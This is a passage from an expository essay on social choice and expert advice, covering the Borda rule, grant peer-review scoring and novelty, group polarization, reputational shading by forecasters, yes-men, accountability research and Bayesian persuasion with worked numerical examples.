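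Suppose a resident's three options are worth 10, 6 and 1 to him, but we don't know which is which. If he ranks the car park between the lawn and the skate park, the gap between those two is 10 − 1 = 9. If he ranks the car park first, the gap is 6 − 1 = 5, and if he ranks it last, the gap is 10 − 6 = 4. The first gap is twice the average of the other two. This holds on average for any values, provided we have no prior reason to expect one option to be worth more than another or any two to be alike. The Borda rule counts the 45 residents' preference double, which gives the lawn 90 points against the skate park's 55, a lead of 35.

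Maskin turns this into a theorem. Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded the modern theory of voting, required that a group's choice between two options depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Maskin lets it also depend on how many other options each voter places between them. Only the Borda rule satisfies this weaker requirement together with several mild conditions that nearly all familiar voting rules meet. Maskin's proof treats the voters as a continuous mass, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, give a version for finite groups such as committees.

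Maskin also objects to having voters grade the options. We can check whether someone prefers the lawn to the skate park by offering her the choice, but no such test shows whether she really thinks the lawn is "good". And voters have a reason to exaggerate their grades even when there are only two options.

I find the defence convincing for a town that adopts a voting rule before anyone knows what it will be used for, which is the situation Maskin has in mind, but much weaker when somebody picks the options. Suppose the 45 residents actually rank the skate park second and the car park last. The skate park then wins by 155 points to 145. But if a supporter of the lawn adds a fourth option, the same lawn without benches, and everyone ranks it just below the original, the lawn wins by 245 to 210, just as essay D helped essay C. Those 45 residents now rank an option between the lawn and the skate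 park, but that doesn't show how strongly they prefer one to the other.

Voters can also undo the compromise by misreporting their preferences. In the original vote, if 36 of the skate park's supporters falsely rank the lawn last, the lawn's total falls to 109 and the skate park wins with 110. So the Borda rule reliably finds the broadly acceptable option only when voters are honest and nobody has padded the list of options. These weaknesses matter beyond elections. A reward model is a program that learns from people's comparisons to give any answer a single score, and under idealized conditions, the usual way of training one also ranks answers by the Borda rule.

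### Averaged scores and research grants

We can look for the same effects in the committees that fund research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life sciences research, has panels of about twenty scientists score each proposal from 1 to 9. It averages the scores and funds proposals in order, best average first, until the money runs out, with exceptions about 5% of the time. Critics have long said that this favours safe, incremental work over bold projects that divide reviewers.

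In *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader tested whether scientists would choose projects by their average score if the decision were theirs. In the main study, 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants acted as the official who picks the winners. Each ranked four sets of four projects. Each project had the title and abstract of a real grant, thirty scores from an imaginary panel, and the average and a measure of the spread of those scores. The experimenters varied the scores independently of the participants' own views so that they could separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of a low average.

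The measure of disagreement that matters here is the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Someone who cared only about the mean would ignore it. These scientists were willing to give up 0.1 points of mean score for one more unit of variance. (The NIH treats 1 as the best score, but Carson and colleagues turn the scale round for their analysis, so 9 is best here.) We can therefore write the value of a project to them roughly as

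$$\text{value} = \text{mean} + 0.1 \times \text{variance}$$

A proposal with a mean score of 7 and a variance of 0.5 has a value of 7.05. A proposal with a mean of 6.5 and a variance of 6, about what a panel split evenly between 9s and 4s would produce, has a value of 7.1. The second proposal therefore ranks higher, although the NIH would rank it half a point behind the first.

The scientists had a modest preference for projects on which reviewers disagreed. An increase of one standard deviation in the mean review score made a project 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen, while the same increase in the variance of the scores added 1.8 points. Scientists whose own work was close to a project gave disagreement more weight, and those whose work was furthest from it gave disagreement almost none. In a second study, 250 other scientists each chose four projects out of ten and then had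 to drop one. They tended to drop a project on which reviewers disagreed, so the preference for disagreement weakened when money was short.

Carson and colleagues then applied these preferences to four sets of project scores. About 5% of funding decisions changed on average, or 10% with the preferences of the scientists closest to each project's field. In one set the figure reached 20%. The NIH spends so much that even 5% is a great deal of money, but most projects would get the same decision under either rule. The study also doesn't show whether the contested projects would have produced better science, because it measures what scientists want to fund. Researchers would need to compare individual scores with later results, and the NIH doesn't give them those scores.

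### Averaging or the reviewers' own taste

Averaging hurts bold proposals only if reviewers disagree about them. If every reviewer dislikes a proposal, it will do badly however their scores are combined.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, provide the best evidence on this point. They worked with an American medical school running a real competition for research ideas on endocrine disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 of the 150 proposals from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. The organizers assigned the proposals at random and withheld the applicants' names.

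To measure novelty, the team took the subject keywords a librarian had attached to each proposal and calculated what share of the possible pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. After adjustments for topic, length, the applicant's record and other features, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. At low levels, a little more novelty raised scores. The penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

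This result is less solid than the 2,130 random pairs suggest. Randomly assigning evaluators let the team compare how different evaluators scored the same proposal, but nobody can assign novelty at random. The novelty estimate also uses only 689 pairs, because the team had the necessary background data only for applicants from the school itself. Without the adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments remove misleading differences between proposals, and adding further ones didn't weaken the result. They still can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

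The estimate, if we accept it, suggests that novel proposals lose because of the reviewers' taste rather than because of averaging. A proposal that loses through averaging should get some very high marks along with the low ones, but the scores of the most novel proposals were no more spread out than those of the others. Reviewers tended to mark them down, so they would also have done badly under the median, and a bonus for variance would have helped them little. In the essay example, this corresponds to a student with two careful examiners. The conventional proposal is already close to what most of the judges want, so it isn't a compromise between rival ideals.

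Two other findings, neither of which depends on how a panel combines its scores, point to individual caution. *Peer review* (2022) reports an experiment with mock grant reviews in which a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores better than its strengths did. *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) describes a study of the European Research Council, which exists to fund ambitious research. Early-career applicants with a history of novel work were less likely to win a grant than those without one.

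Seeing each other's scores may make reviewers even more cautious. Stephan and Franzoni report an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which panel members lowered their scores after learning that a colleague had given a lower one, but didn't raise them after seeing a higher one. A single sceptic can therefore lower the average both through his own score and by leading others to lower theirs. By contrast, Carson and colleagues found that when scientists read a finished set of scores, a 1 counted against a project about as much as a 9 counted in its favour. The difference suggests that a panel might treat bold proposals better if its members didn't share their scores.

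A newer field experiment may help to isolate reviewers' attitude to risk. Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a plan for 532 reviewer-proposal pairs. Three reviewers of each proposal fill in the usual form. The fourth lists the project's possible outcomes, with a value and a probability for each, before giving the usual scores. The registration, last updated in October 2025, contains no results. The last reviewer to join always gets the new form, which weakens the design because people who join late may differ from those who join early. The experiment will also be of limited use for understanding averaging, because it mainly examines how a single reviewer arrives at a score.

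### Whether applicants play safe in advance

Panels can only choose among the proposals they receive, so most of the blandness may come from applicants who expect a cautious panel and submit safe proposals. Whether they should do so depends on the size of the panel and how good a score they need.

Suppose an applicant can submit either a safe project that every reviewer gives a 7 or a divisive one that each reviewer is equally likely to give a 9 or a 4. If funding requires an average of at least 7, the safe project always succeeds. The divisive one succeeds half the time with one reviewer, about a quarter of the time with twenty, and about 3% of the time with a hundred, because its average is more likely to be close to 6.5 when the panel is large.

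If funding requires an average of 8, the safe project never succeeds. With three reviewers, the divisive one has a one-in-eight chance, so a sensible applicant takes the gamble, as the student competing for a prize does. Fierce competition therefore doesn't always encourage caution, but it does when reviewers share a dislike of bold work, as Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest they may, or when the panel is so large that a divisive project has practically no chance of averaging 8.

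There is little direct evidence on whether applicants hold back risky ideas. Stephan and Franzoni suggest they might but cite no measurements, and researchers who study the NIH see only the proposals that won funding. Boudreau and colleagues cite an older finding that between a third and a half of rejected applicants abandon that line of research. Rejection might therefore make a field more cautious over time even if no applicant avoids risk on a first attempt.

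The NIH's Pioneer Award is meant for high-risk research and doesn't require preliminary results, yet only about 5% of applicants win. Some people worry that these odds discourage scientists from applying. If few bold proposals arrive, we can't tell whether scientists lack bold ideas, fear the reviewers or have decided, given the odds, to spend the month on research instead of an application.

### When discussion pushes groups to extremes

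Discussion generally moves a group further in the direction its members already lean, a pattern known as *group polarization*. In 1961 James Stoner found that groups discussing risky choices recommended more risk than their members had favoured on average beforehand. Later experiments found shifts towards caution on other questions. This large body of research in social psychology seems to contradict the idea that committees settle on the middle.

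In a well-known Colorado study, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex unions with people from their own city. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Views within each group also became more similar.

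Psychologists usually give two explanations for why a group that leans one way moves further in that direction. Most of the arguments members bring support that side, so they hear new reasons for what they already believed. Members also like to be seen as good representatives of the group's view, so when they find that others share it, they take a slightly more extreme position.

The median voter theorem still holds here, because it applies to members' ideals at the time of the vote. Suppose five trustees all want to raise a £10 ticket price, with ideals of £11, £12, £12, £13 and £14. An hour's discussion of the leaking roof moves their ideals to £14, £15, £15, £16 and £16. The median still wins the vote, but it is now £15, which is more than any of them wanted before the discussion. Visitors will think that price extreme, even though it is in the middle of what the trustees now want.

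The effect of discussion therefore depends a good deal on what the members already think. Members who lean the same way tend to become more extreme together, while a group divided evenly between two camps often moves towards the centre, because each side hears arguments it hadn't considered. Grant reviewers who already distrust novelty could become more cautious by talking, although Lane and colleagues' experiment doesn't show this, since its reviewers saw each other's scores but didn't argue. If a like-minded committee talks before it votes, its average view is likely to move, so a writer may do better with an answer slightly more extreme than the one the members would have chosen before the discussion.

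## Why experts shade their advice toward what is already believed

A forecaster who wants to look skilled often does better by *shading*, which means reporting something closer to the common view than her own belief is. This is true even though her clients all want accuracy, so she has no conflicting tastes to balance. Unlike a committee that scores the answer in front of it, her clients can also wait for the outcome and use it to judge her skill.

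### A forecaster who wants to look skilled

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) explain the incentive in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Suppose an economist has to forecast how much house prices in her city will change over the next year. Public information, which her clients also have, suggests no change. Her own research, which they can't see, points to a rise of 4%. The two sources are equally reliable, each with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 2 percentage points, so her best guess is halfway between them, at 2%. In general, the honest forecast is

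$$h = w s + (1-w)m$$

where $s$ is what her research shows, $m$ is the public expectation, and $w$ is the weight her research deserves. That weight is the precision of her research (one divided by the variance) as a share of the two precisions added together, which here is one half.

A forecaster who predicts 2% when her research showed 4% is properly accounting for the chance that the research is wrong, not being timid. Honest forecasts vary less than outcomes for this reason, and Ottaviani and Sørensen complain that the popular press often mistakes this smaller variation for herding.

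Neither the economist nor her clients know how skilled she is. A skilled economist's research usually comes close to the truth, so the clients would like to compare her research with what prices did. If they believe her forecast is honest, they can work out what her research showed. A forecast of 2% must have come from research that showed 4%, so they will compare 4% with the outcome. That is bad for her reputation, because she expects the outcome to be about 2%.

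She would rather they thought her research showed 2%. If it had, she would honestly forecast 1%, so she forecasts 1%.

| Forecast | Research result the clients infer | Expected squared gap between that result and the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (honest) | 4% | 6 |
| 1% | 2% | **2** |
| 0% | 0% | 6 |

Even the best row has an expected gap of 2, because she can't be sure what prices will do. Her best forecast would be the same under any penalty that grows with the gap and treats errors in both directions alike. In effect, she has discounted her research twice:

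$$d = w^2 s + (1-w^2)m$$

She shades her forecast because the clients use it to infer what her research shows. If they promised in advance to judge her only by the squared distance between her forecast and the outcome, she would forecast 2%, because the mean is the best answer under a squared penalty. Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities rely on a similar promise. She would also have no incentive to shade if there were no public information or if her research were never wrong, since in both cases her best guess would be what her research shows.

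### When clients expect shading

Clients who follow this reasoning will infer 4% from a forecast of 1%, because they know the economist forecasts 1% when her research shows 4%. To make them infer 2%, she now has to forecast 0.5%, and if they adjust again, 0.25%. No rule that gives each research result its own forecast can last, because whichever rule the clients expect, she gains by giving the forecast that rule assigns to 2%.

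She can still tell them the direction. Suppose the clients pay attention only to whether she says "up" or "down". With research showing 4%, she thinks a rise is more likely than a fall, and "up" will do more for her reputation if prices do rise, so she has no reason to lie. Clients who hear "up" don't know whether her research showed 4% or 0.1%. They average over all the positive results she might have had and expect a rise of about 1.13%. If she says "down", they expect a fall of the same size. In general, the two messages mean

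$$m \pm \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2w}{\pi}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the public expectation, in this case 2.

This advice is unbiased, since price changes after she says "up" do average 1.13%, but it leaves out most of the detail. Because the clients are suspicious, she gives a vague answer instead of a shaded one, and neither side can fix this alone. In a worse case, the clients ignore everything she says, so she has no reason to say anything informative, and they are right to ignore her.

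In a companion paper, *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show that the problem hardly depends on the bell curves in this example. ("Cheap talk" is economists' term for messages that take no money or effort to send.) They also describe a simpler case with two possible outcomes. Say a political consultant has private polls that pick the winner 70% of the time. As long as the common view gives the favourite no more than a 70% chance, she can safely report a poll that puts the underdog ahead. If the common view gives the favourite 80%, she will still think the favourite has a 63% chance after seeing such a poll, so she looks best by naming the favourite.

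The consultant honestly names the candidate she thinks will win, but her clients never hear about the poll. The omission might matter little if she were their only source. But if five consultants each have an independent poll favouring the underdog and all five name the favourite, the clients miss five polls that together would have changed their minds.

Experts can also protect themselves by leaving out conditions. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) models an expert who can recommend either a simple rule or one that depends on a further condition he has identified. His reputation depends on whether the client takes the right action. If looking incompetent would hurt him enough, even a competent expert recommends the simple rule and so looks like someone who knows less.

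### Why contests make forecasters bold

Newspapers often rank forecasters and write about the winner. Suppose an economist enters a contest with a very large number of other forecasters, each with their own research, and those who come closest to the outcome share a prize.

An honest forecast gives the forecaster her best chance of being right. But all the entrants give some weight to the public expectation, so their forecasts cluster around zero, and anyone who is right about a small change has to share the prize with many others. If her honest forecast is 2% and she submits a slightly higher number, her chance of being right barely falls, but she would share the prize with noticeably fewer people, so she gains by exaggerating.

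If all her rivals were honest, she should forecast the full 4% and ignore the public expectation altogether. But her rivals think the same way, and as they spread out there is less to gain from avoiding the crowd. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that everyone settles on the same weight for their own research:

$$C = \frac{\sqrt{r^2+4r}-r}{2}$$

Here $r$ is the precision of the research divided by the precision of the public expectation. When the two are equally precise, the weight is 0.618 instead of the 0.5 of an honest forecast, so the economist forecasts 2.47%.

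| How clients judge the economist | Her forecast when her research shows 4% | Average squared error over many forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| By the size of her error, as promised in advance | 2% | 2.00 |
| By the skill they infer, believing she is honest | 1% | 2.50 |
| By the skill they infer, expecting her to shade | "up", which they take to mean 1.13% | 2.73 |
| By whether she comes closest in a contest | 2.47% | 2.11 |

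The economist has the same research and beliefs in every row. Without any forecast, the clients' average squared error would be 4, so even the vague advice is worth having. In this example, the trusting clients get more accurate numbers than the suspicious ones, although the economist is deceiving them. The contest does less damage than either of those cases. Clients who know how contests work can also divide 2.47 by 0.618 to recover her research exactly, which they can't do if she only says "up".

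Most forecasters care both about their reputation for skill and about beating their rivals. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) models the two motives together. The more weight reputation has, the more forecasters shade their forecasts toward what is already believed, and beyond a certain point their forecasts become vague. At one exact balance, the distortions from the two motives cancel out and every forecaster is honest, but there is no particular reason to expect that balance in real careers.

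Clients can also encourage honesty by choosing among advisers. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a client who hears from more than one adviser and has some freedom to choose whom to reward when they seem equally credible. That freedom can remove the incentive to repeat the common view. The paper applies the result to a person comparing two chatbots, which can make truthful reporting the better strategy for the chatbot that has real information.

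We have assumed so far that the economist doesn't know how skilled she is. If she does know, she has a further reason to be bold. Good forecasters have more reliable research, so their honest forecasts are further from the public expectation on average, and a bold forecast therefore looks like a sign of skill. This may be why older forecasters, who have had time to find out how good they are, tend to deviate more from the consensus, as Ottaviani and Sørensen note.

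*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) predicts the reverse, that experts with better reputations need to be more confident before they recommend a risk. In its model, people notice an eminent expert's failures more, and a failure reveals more about such an expert than a success does. The paper also gives an example in which failures aren't more revealing than successes, and there experts with better reputations can need less confidence. A famous surgeon and a famous stock-picker might well differ in this way, because patients expect success while investors are used to misses.

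### A laboratory test

Researchers usually can't see what a forecaster privately knows, so they have difficulty telling when one is shading a forecast. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this problem by supplying the private information themselves. Their main experiment had 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan, some acting as reporters and the rest as evaluators.

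A computer drew a ball from one of two equally likely urns. The ball had a coloured shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange, and the core stood for the truth. The reporter saw only the shell and sent the evaluator a report of its colour. In the informative urn the shell always matched the core, and in the other it matched only by chance, half the time, so the shell was right 75% of the time overall. The evaluator saw the report and then the core, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The higher the estimate, the more the reporter earned.

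In some rounds 60% of the cores were blue, and in others 80%. Reporters had to report a blue shell truthfully but could call an orange shell blue. Before each draw, they chose whether to report the shell's color honestly or say "blue" whatever they saw.

With 80% blue cores, an orange shell still leaves a 57% chance that the core is blue. The theory says that reporters should then always say "blue". With 60% blue cores, the chance after an orange shell is only a third, and honesty pays if evaluators expect it. (If they expect everyone to say "blue", then saying "blue" pays instead.)

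Among experienced participants, reporters chose the honest plan 37% of the time when 80% of the cores were blue and 49% of the time when 60% were. The change was in the predicted direction but smaller than one would expect if everyone were calculating. About 41% of reporters mostly said "blue" under both conditions, and 30% were mostly honest under both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15% were mostly honest at 60% and mostly dishonest at 80%, as the theory predicts.

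The evaluators followed the theory's predictions less closely than the reporters did. Reporters lied more when 80% of the cores were blue than when 60% were, so a report of "blue" was weaker evidence about the urn. Evaluators should therefore have reacted less to whether the report was right, but they reacted more. After a wrong "blue", their average estimate of the chance that the urn was informative was 30% in the 80% condition and 35% in the 60% condition. Given how reporters actually behaved, the correct estimates were about 44% and 40%. Meloso and colleagues suggest that evaluators took accuracy as a sign of honesty. "Blue" was right more often in the 80% condition, so reporters seemed more honest there even though they lied more.

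This mistake made lying less profitable than it would have been with perfectly rational evaluators, but lying was still more profitable than honesty in the 80% condition. In the 60% condition, honesty was very slightly more profitable, yet reporters lied about half the time.

To test whether reporters worried that evaluators wouldn't trust them, Meloso and colleagues had 47 other people play against a computer programmed to believe every report. When 60% of the cores were blue, the share of honest plans rose by 17 percentage points, to about two-thirds. When 80% were blue, it didn't change. Another 48 people played against a computer programmed to start out unsure and learn from experience, and they behaved much like the people who had played with human evaluators. So people respond to the incentive to hide unusual evidence, and many hide it even when they have little to gain, unless they're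 sure of being believed.

### Evidence from published forecasts

Outside the laboratory, researchers look for patterns in forecasters' mistakes that honest forecasts don't show. If forecasters shade their forecasts toward the public expectation, outcomes should tend to lie further from that expectation than the forecasts do. If they exaggerate how much they differ from it, as in a contest, outcomes should tend to lie closer to it than the forecasts do.

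Marinovic and colleagues report mixed results for stock analysts. Two studies of earnings forecasts found that analysts exaggerate. But a study of buy and sell recommendations found that share prices react more strongly to those far from the consensus. This would make sense if analysts are reluctant to stand out and investors therefore take them seriously when they do.

Marinovic and colleagues also analyzed 1,318 forecasts of annual US economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. They estimate that forecasters gave their own information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that honest forecasts would have given it. The estimate treats each year as independent and assumes that all forecasters start from the same public expectation. Overconfidence would also produce this pattern, because an economist who overrates her own research will give it too much weight even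 if she is honest.

In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) try to separate strategy from overconfidence using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about forty forecasters predict economic statistics every quarter. They test whether forecasters give enough weight to the average forecast from the previous survey, which everyone can see. For all fifteen statistics tested, forecasters gave it too little weight, and they usually gave too much to their other information.

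Gemmi and Valchev ran the same test on forecasts that US Federal Reserve staff, who have no customers to impress, prepare for internal use and release only after five years. A score of zero on the measure of neglect means that forecasters used the public average properly. For total output in current prices, the score was 0.75 in the survey and −0.03 at the Federal Reserve. Most other statistics showed a similar contrast, but government spending and consumer prices did not. This is good evidence that competition plays a part, though the Federal Reserve differs in other ways. Its staff pool what they know, which may also make them less likely to overrate any one person's research.

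The exaggeration makes the average forecast more precise, because each forecaster's private errors differ and largely cancel out in the average, whereas errors in the shared public information don't. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the average is between 30% and 100% more precise than it would be if everyone reported honestly.

Published numerical forecasts therefore give little support to the idea that experts stay close to the common view. But these forecasters work in public alongside dozens of rivals, where standing out has obvious rewards. An adviser who has one employer and no public ranking is more like the economist whose clients are judging her skill, and such advice seldom ends up in a dataset.

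### Named and anonymous forecasts

One way to detect shading is to compare what people say under their own names with what they say anonymously. The Survey of Professional Forecasters doesn't attach names to its forecasts. One of its organizers, Dean Croushore, explained in 1993 that this should let economists take extreme positions they believe in without pressure to conform. But he also noted that nobody can hold them to account for bad forecasts.

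Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in this survey were even more spread out than those in *Business Week*. Anonymity could free forecasters from the pull of the consensus, but it could equally lead them to exaggerate more. People in the industry also say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they prepared for publication, because making a second set is extra work, and this would weaken the comparison. Gemmi and Valchev agree that forecasters do this, which is why they can look for the effects of public competition in an anonymous survey.

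A better comparison would be between similar people who do and don't sign their work. Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* studies what happened when Thomson Reuters, a financial information company, made some analysts' research anonymous. Their earnings forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate than those of analysts who were still named. The effect was stronger for analysts who were hard to identify in other ways, as one would expect if anonymity was the cause.

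Excessive optimism among analysts differs from shading toward the consensus. Researchers usually attribute it to analysts' wish to stay on good terms with the companies they cover, which can give them information and bring business to their employers. An analyst with this motive knows what her judge would like to hear.

### Yes men

In 1993 the economist Canice Prendergast published a theory of why employees tell their bosses what the bosses already think. It applies even to bosses who want the truth and don't enjoy flattery. They can't check a report in time, so they compare it with their own information and reward the employee if the two agree.

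Say an employee has to estimate how many staff a new shop will need. Her research suggests 8, and she has heard that her boss's research, which is just as good, suggests 4. Without other evidence, her best estimate is 6. But if her bonus depends on how close her report is to the boss's figure, she should report 4. In Prendergast's model the employee has only a rough idea of what the boss thinks, so she moves her report only part of the way from her best estimate toward the boss's figure.

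If the firm abolished the bonus, the employee might have no reason to do any research. Rewarding her for agreeing with the boss makes her work, because both are investigating the same shop and her research helps her predict the boss's figure, but it also makes her report less honest. Prendergast concludes that firms may have to choose between effort and honesty, and that some would do better to weaken the link between pay and evaluation.

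Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that their forecaster shades forecasts towards what everyone believed beforehand, whereas Prendergast's employee shades reports towards what the boss privately knows. An employee whose boss has unusual views will therefore give unusual advice.

If the employee has heard nothing about the boss's figure, 8 is her best guess of both his figure and the truth, so she reports it honestly. Uncertainty about the judge removes the distortion here, whereas in the essay example it was the reason to compromise. The student's examiners have different tastes, and she can't learn which of them will mark her essay by studying her topic. The boss wants to know how many staff the shop needs, so an employee who can't guess his opinion does best by getting the answer right.

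### Audiences with unknown views

Psychologists have studied the same question by telling people they will have to justify their opinions. In an experiment Philip Tetlock published in 1983, participants wrote down their thoughts on issues such as capital punishment. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative or a person whose views they didn't know. Participants who knew the person's views shifted their own towards those views, while those who didn't know thought about the issues in more complex ways and gave more weight to considerations on both sides.

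In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that expecting to answer to an audience makes people think more self-critically only under fairly demanding conditions. People must learn about the audience before they make up their minds, and they must not know its views. The audience should also seem well informed, have a good reason for asking, and care about accuracy and how people reach their conclusions. People who learn about the audience only after committing themselves tend to put the extra effort into defending what they have already said.

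Tetlock's participants seem to have changed what they thought as well as what they said. This complicates the economists' account, in which experts know what they believe and decide how much of it to report. Someone who expects questions from a stranger may write a balanced answer because she has considered the objections and found them stronger than she had thought. Her answer could look just like that of a colleague who is hiding a firm view.

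More careful thought doesn't always improve the answer. In 1989 Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from how much they studied, and gave some of them irrelevant details about the student. The details made predictions more moderate, especially among people who expected to justify their predictions, because they tried harder to use all the information, including the useless part. In the same year Itamar Simonson found that shoppers tend to favour a product that falls between two more extreme ones, and that this tendency is stronger when they expect to explain their choice to others. A middle option is easy to defend to a stranger because it goes some of the way towards whichever extreme the stranger prefers.

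## Why speakers leave things out when the audience's standard is unknown

The economist whose clients expected her to shade her forecasts could only say "up" or "down", because they wouldn't have believed a number. But speakers also leave things out when the audience would believe every word. A seller who doesn't know what it will take to persuade a buyer can often make more sales by describing his goods less precisely than he could.

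### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how one person can influence another by choosing what information she will receive. The recipient is fully rational. She knows how he chose the information, and she revises her beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

In the main example of "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

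If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with a probability of exactly one half, so the judge convicts all 60.

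She does this although she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, because it is the best she can do with the evidence she has. But the evidence doesn't make her verdicts more accurate overall. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases. With it, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the innocent ones, which is also 70 correct verdicts.

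In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor persuading a judge, the prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge certain of innocence when she acquits and only just convinced of guilt when she convicts. If she were more than convinced, the prosecutor could loosen the investigation to incriminate a few more innocent people, and she would still convict everyone it incriminated. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that optimal persuasion in general has versions of both features.

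### When the speaker doesn't know the threshold

The prosecutor's plan depends on knowing that the judge's threshold for conviction is 50%. If it were 51%, he would lose all 60 cases. Most speakers don't know their judge's threshold that precisely.

Suppose a dealer in second-hand pianos has a technician grade each instrument from 0 to 1, and every grade is equally common. Prices are fixed, and the dealer only wants to sell. He decides in advance how much information about the grade to put on the certificate. A buyer takes the piano if the quality she expects after reading the certificate is at least her threshold, which she knows but the dealer doesn't. In the terms used so far, the judge types differ only in strictness, and the score is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise.

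If a certificate leads buyers to expect quality $m$, the dealer's expected score is the probability that the buyer's threshold is $m$ or lower. Say that thresholds around 0.5 are the most common, and that the probability density falls in a straight line to zero at 0 and at 1, forming a triangle. The chance of a sale is then

$$G(m) = \begin{cases} 2m^2 & \text{if } m \le 0.5 \\ 1-2(1-m)^2 & \text{if } m > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

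This curve is S-shaped. It is convex below 0.5, where each further improvement in expected quality wins more buyers than the last, and concave above 0.5, where each improvement wins fewer. To see how this affects the dealer, we can take two pianos at a time and compare certifying their grades separately with giving both the same certificate.

| Grades of the two pianos | Average chance of a sale with separate grades | Chance of a sale with one shared certificate |
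|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.3 | **10%** | 8% |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 90% | **92%** |

Jensen's inequality explains both rows. Lumping cases together replaces several points on the curve with their average, which helps where the curve is concave and hurts where it is convex.

*Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022) proves that if the threshold distribution has a single peak, the speaker should choose a cutoff, reveal the exact quality of everything below it and pool everything above it. This holds however common the different grades are. If the threshold distribution doesn't have a single peak, there is some mix of grades for which a different policy would be better.

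A dealer can gain by being frank about his worst pianos and vague about his best. A bad piano is unlikely to sell anyway, and identifying it as bad raises the average quality that buyers expect from the rest. The best pianos would sell well under their own grades, so they can share a certificate with mediocre ones and still sell.

To find the cutoff, suppose the dealer raises it slightly. He loses some sales of the pianos he has just moved out of the pool, because buyers now see how poor they are, but the pool's average rises and he sells more of everything still in it. At the best cutoff $w$, these effects balance. If $m$ is the average quality of the pool, the condition is

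$$G(w) = G(m) + G'(m)\,(w-m)$$

The condition is that the tangent to the curve at $m$ meets the curve again at $w$. All grades are equally common, so $m = (1+w)/2$, and substituting this into the condition gives $7w^2 - 6w + 1 = 0$. The relevant solution is $w = (3-\sqrt{2})/7$, or about 0.23.

The dealer therefore certifies the exact grade of any piano below 0.23 and calls every other piano "sound". Buyers expect a sound piano to have a quality of 0.61, and 70% of them would buy at that quality. Overall he sells 55% of his pianos, compared with 50% if he certified every piano or none.

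"Sound" is a vague answer rather than a middle one. The technician knows whether the piano is a 0.3 or a 0.95, but the buyer doesn't find out. All the buyers want the best piano they can get, so there are no differing tastes to compromise between. To give a middle answer, the dealer would have to certify a grade between the ones different buyers hoped to see, and that grade would usually be false.

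### Whether uncertainty means saying less

If the dealer knew that every buyer had a threshold of 0.6, he would put the cutoff at 0.2. The pianos above it average 0.6 in quality, so he would sell all of them, or 80% of his stock. The dealer who doesn't know the threshold pools only 77%, so he is slightly less vague.

A threshold of 0.5 makes a fairer comparison, because it is the peak of the uncertain dealer's distribution. A dealer who knew the threshold was 0.5 could sell every piano without revealing any certificates, because his pianos average 0.5. The uncertain dealer reveals more and loses almost half of those sales because he doesn't know the threshold.

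This is true for any distribution with a single peak. Kolotilin and colleagues show that the average of the best pool is never below the peak. A speaker who knew the threshold was at the peak would include as many poor cases as he could without letting the average fall below it. An uncertain speaker needs some margin for stricter judges, so he leaves out more of the poor cases.

But uncertainty can also make a speaker say less than he would to a judge he knew was strict. If the dealer learned that his next buyer had a threshold of 0.8, he would have to reveal every grade below 0.6 to sell her anything.

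Strictness has a more predictable effect. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that the speaker reveals less when judges become easier to satisfy. He also reveals less when he cares less about the judges' interests, provided that the threshold distribution meets a condition somewhat stronger than having one peak.

The paper applies the theory to a government that can close newspapers but can't edit the daily news. Each newspaper approves of the government if the government's performance is above that newspaper's standard, and criticizes it otherwise. Under similar conditions, the government should close the newspapers with the highest standards and keep the rest open. Readers can then tell roughly how bad a poor performance is, because even some of the remaining newspapers criticize it, but they can't tell a decent performance from an excellent one, because every remaining newspaper approves of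 both. A popular government closes more newspapers than an unpopular one, because its citizens need less persuading.

### Silence after the facts are in

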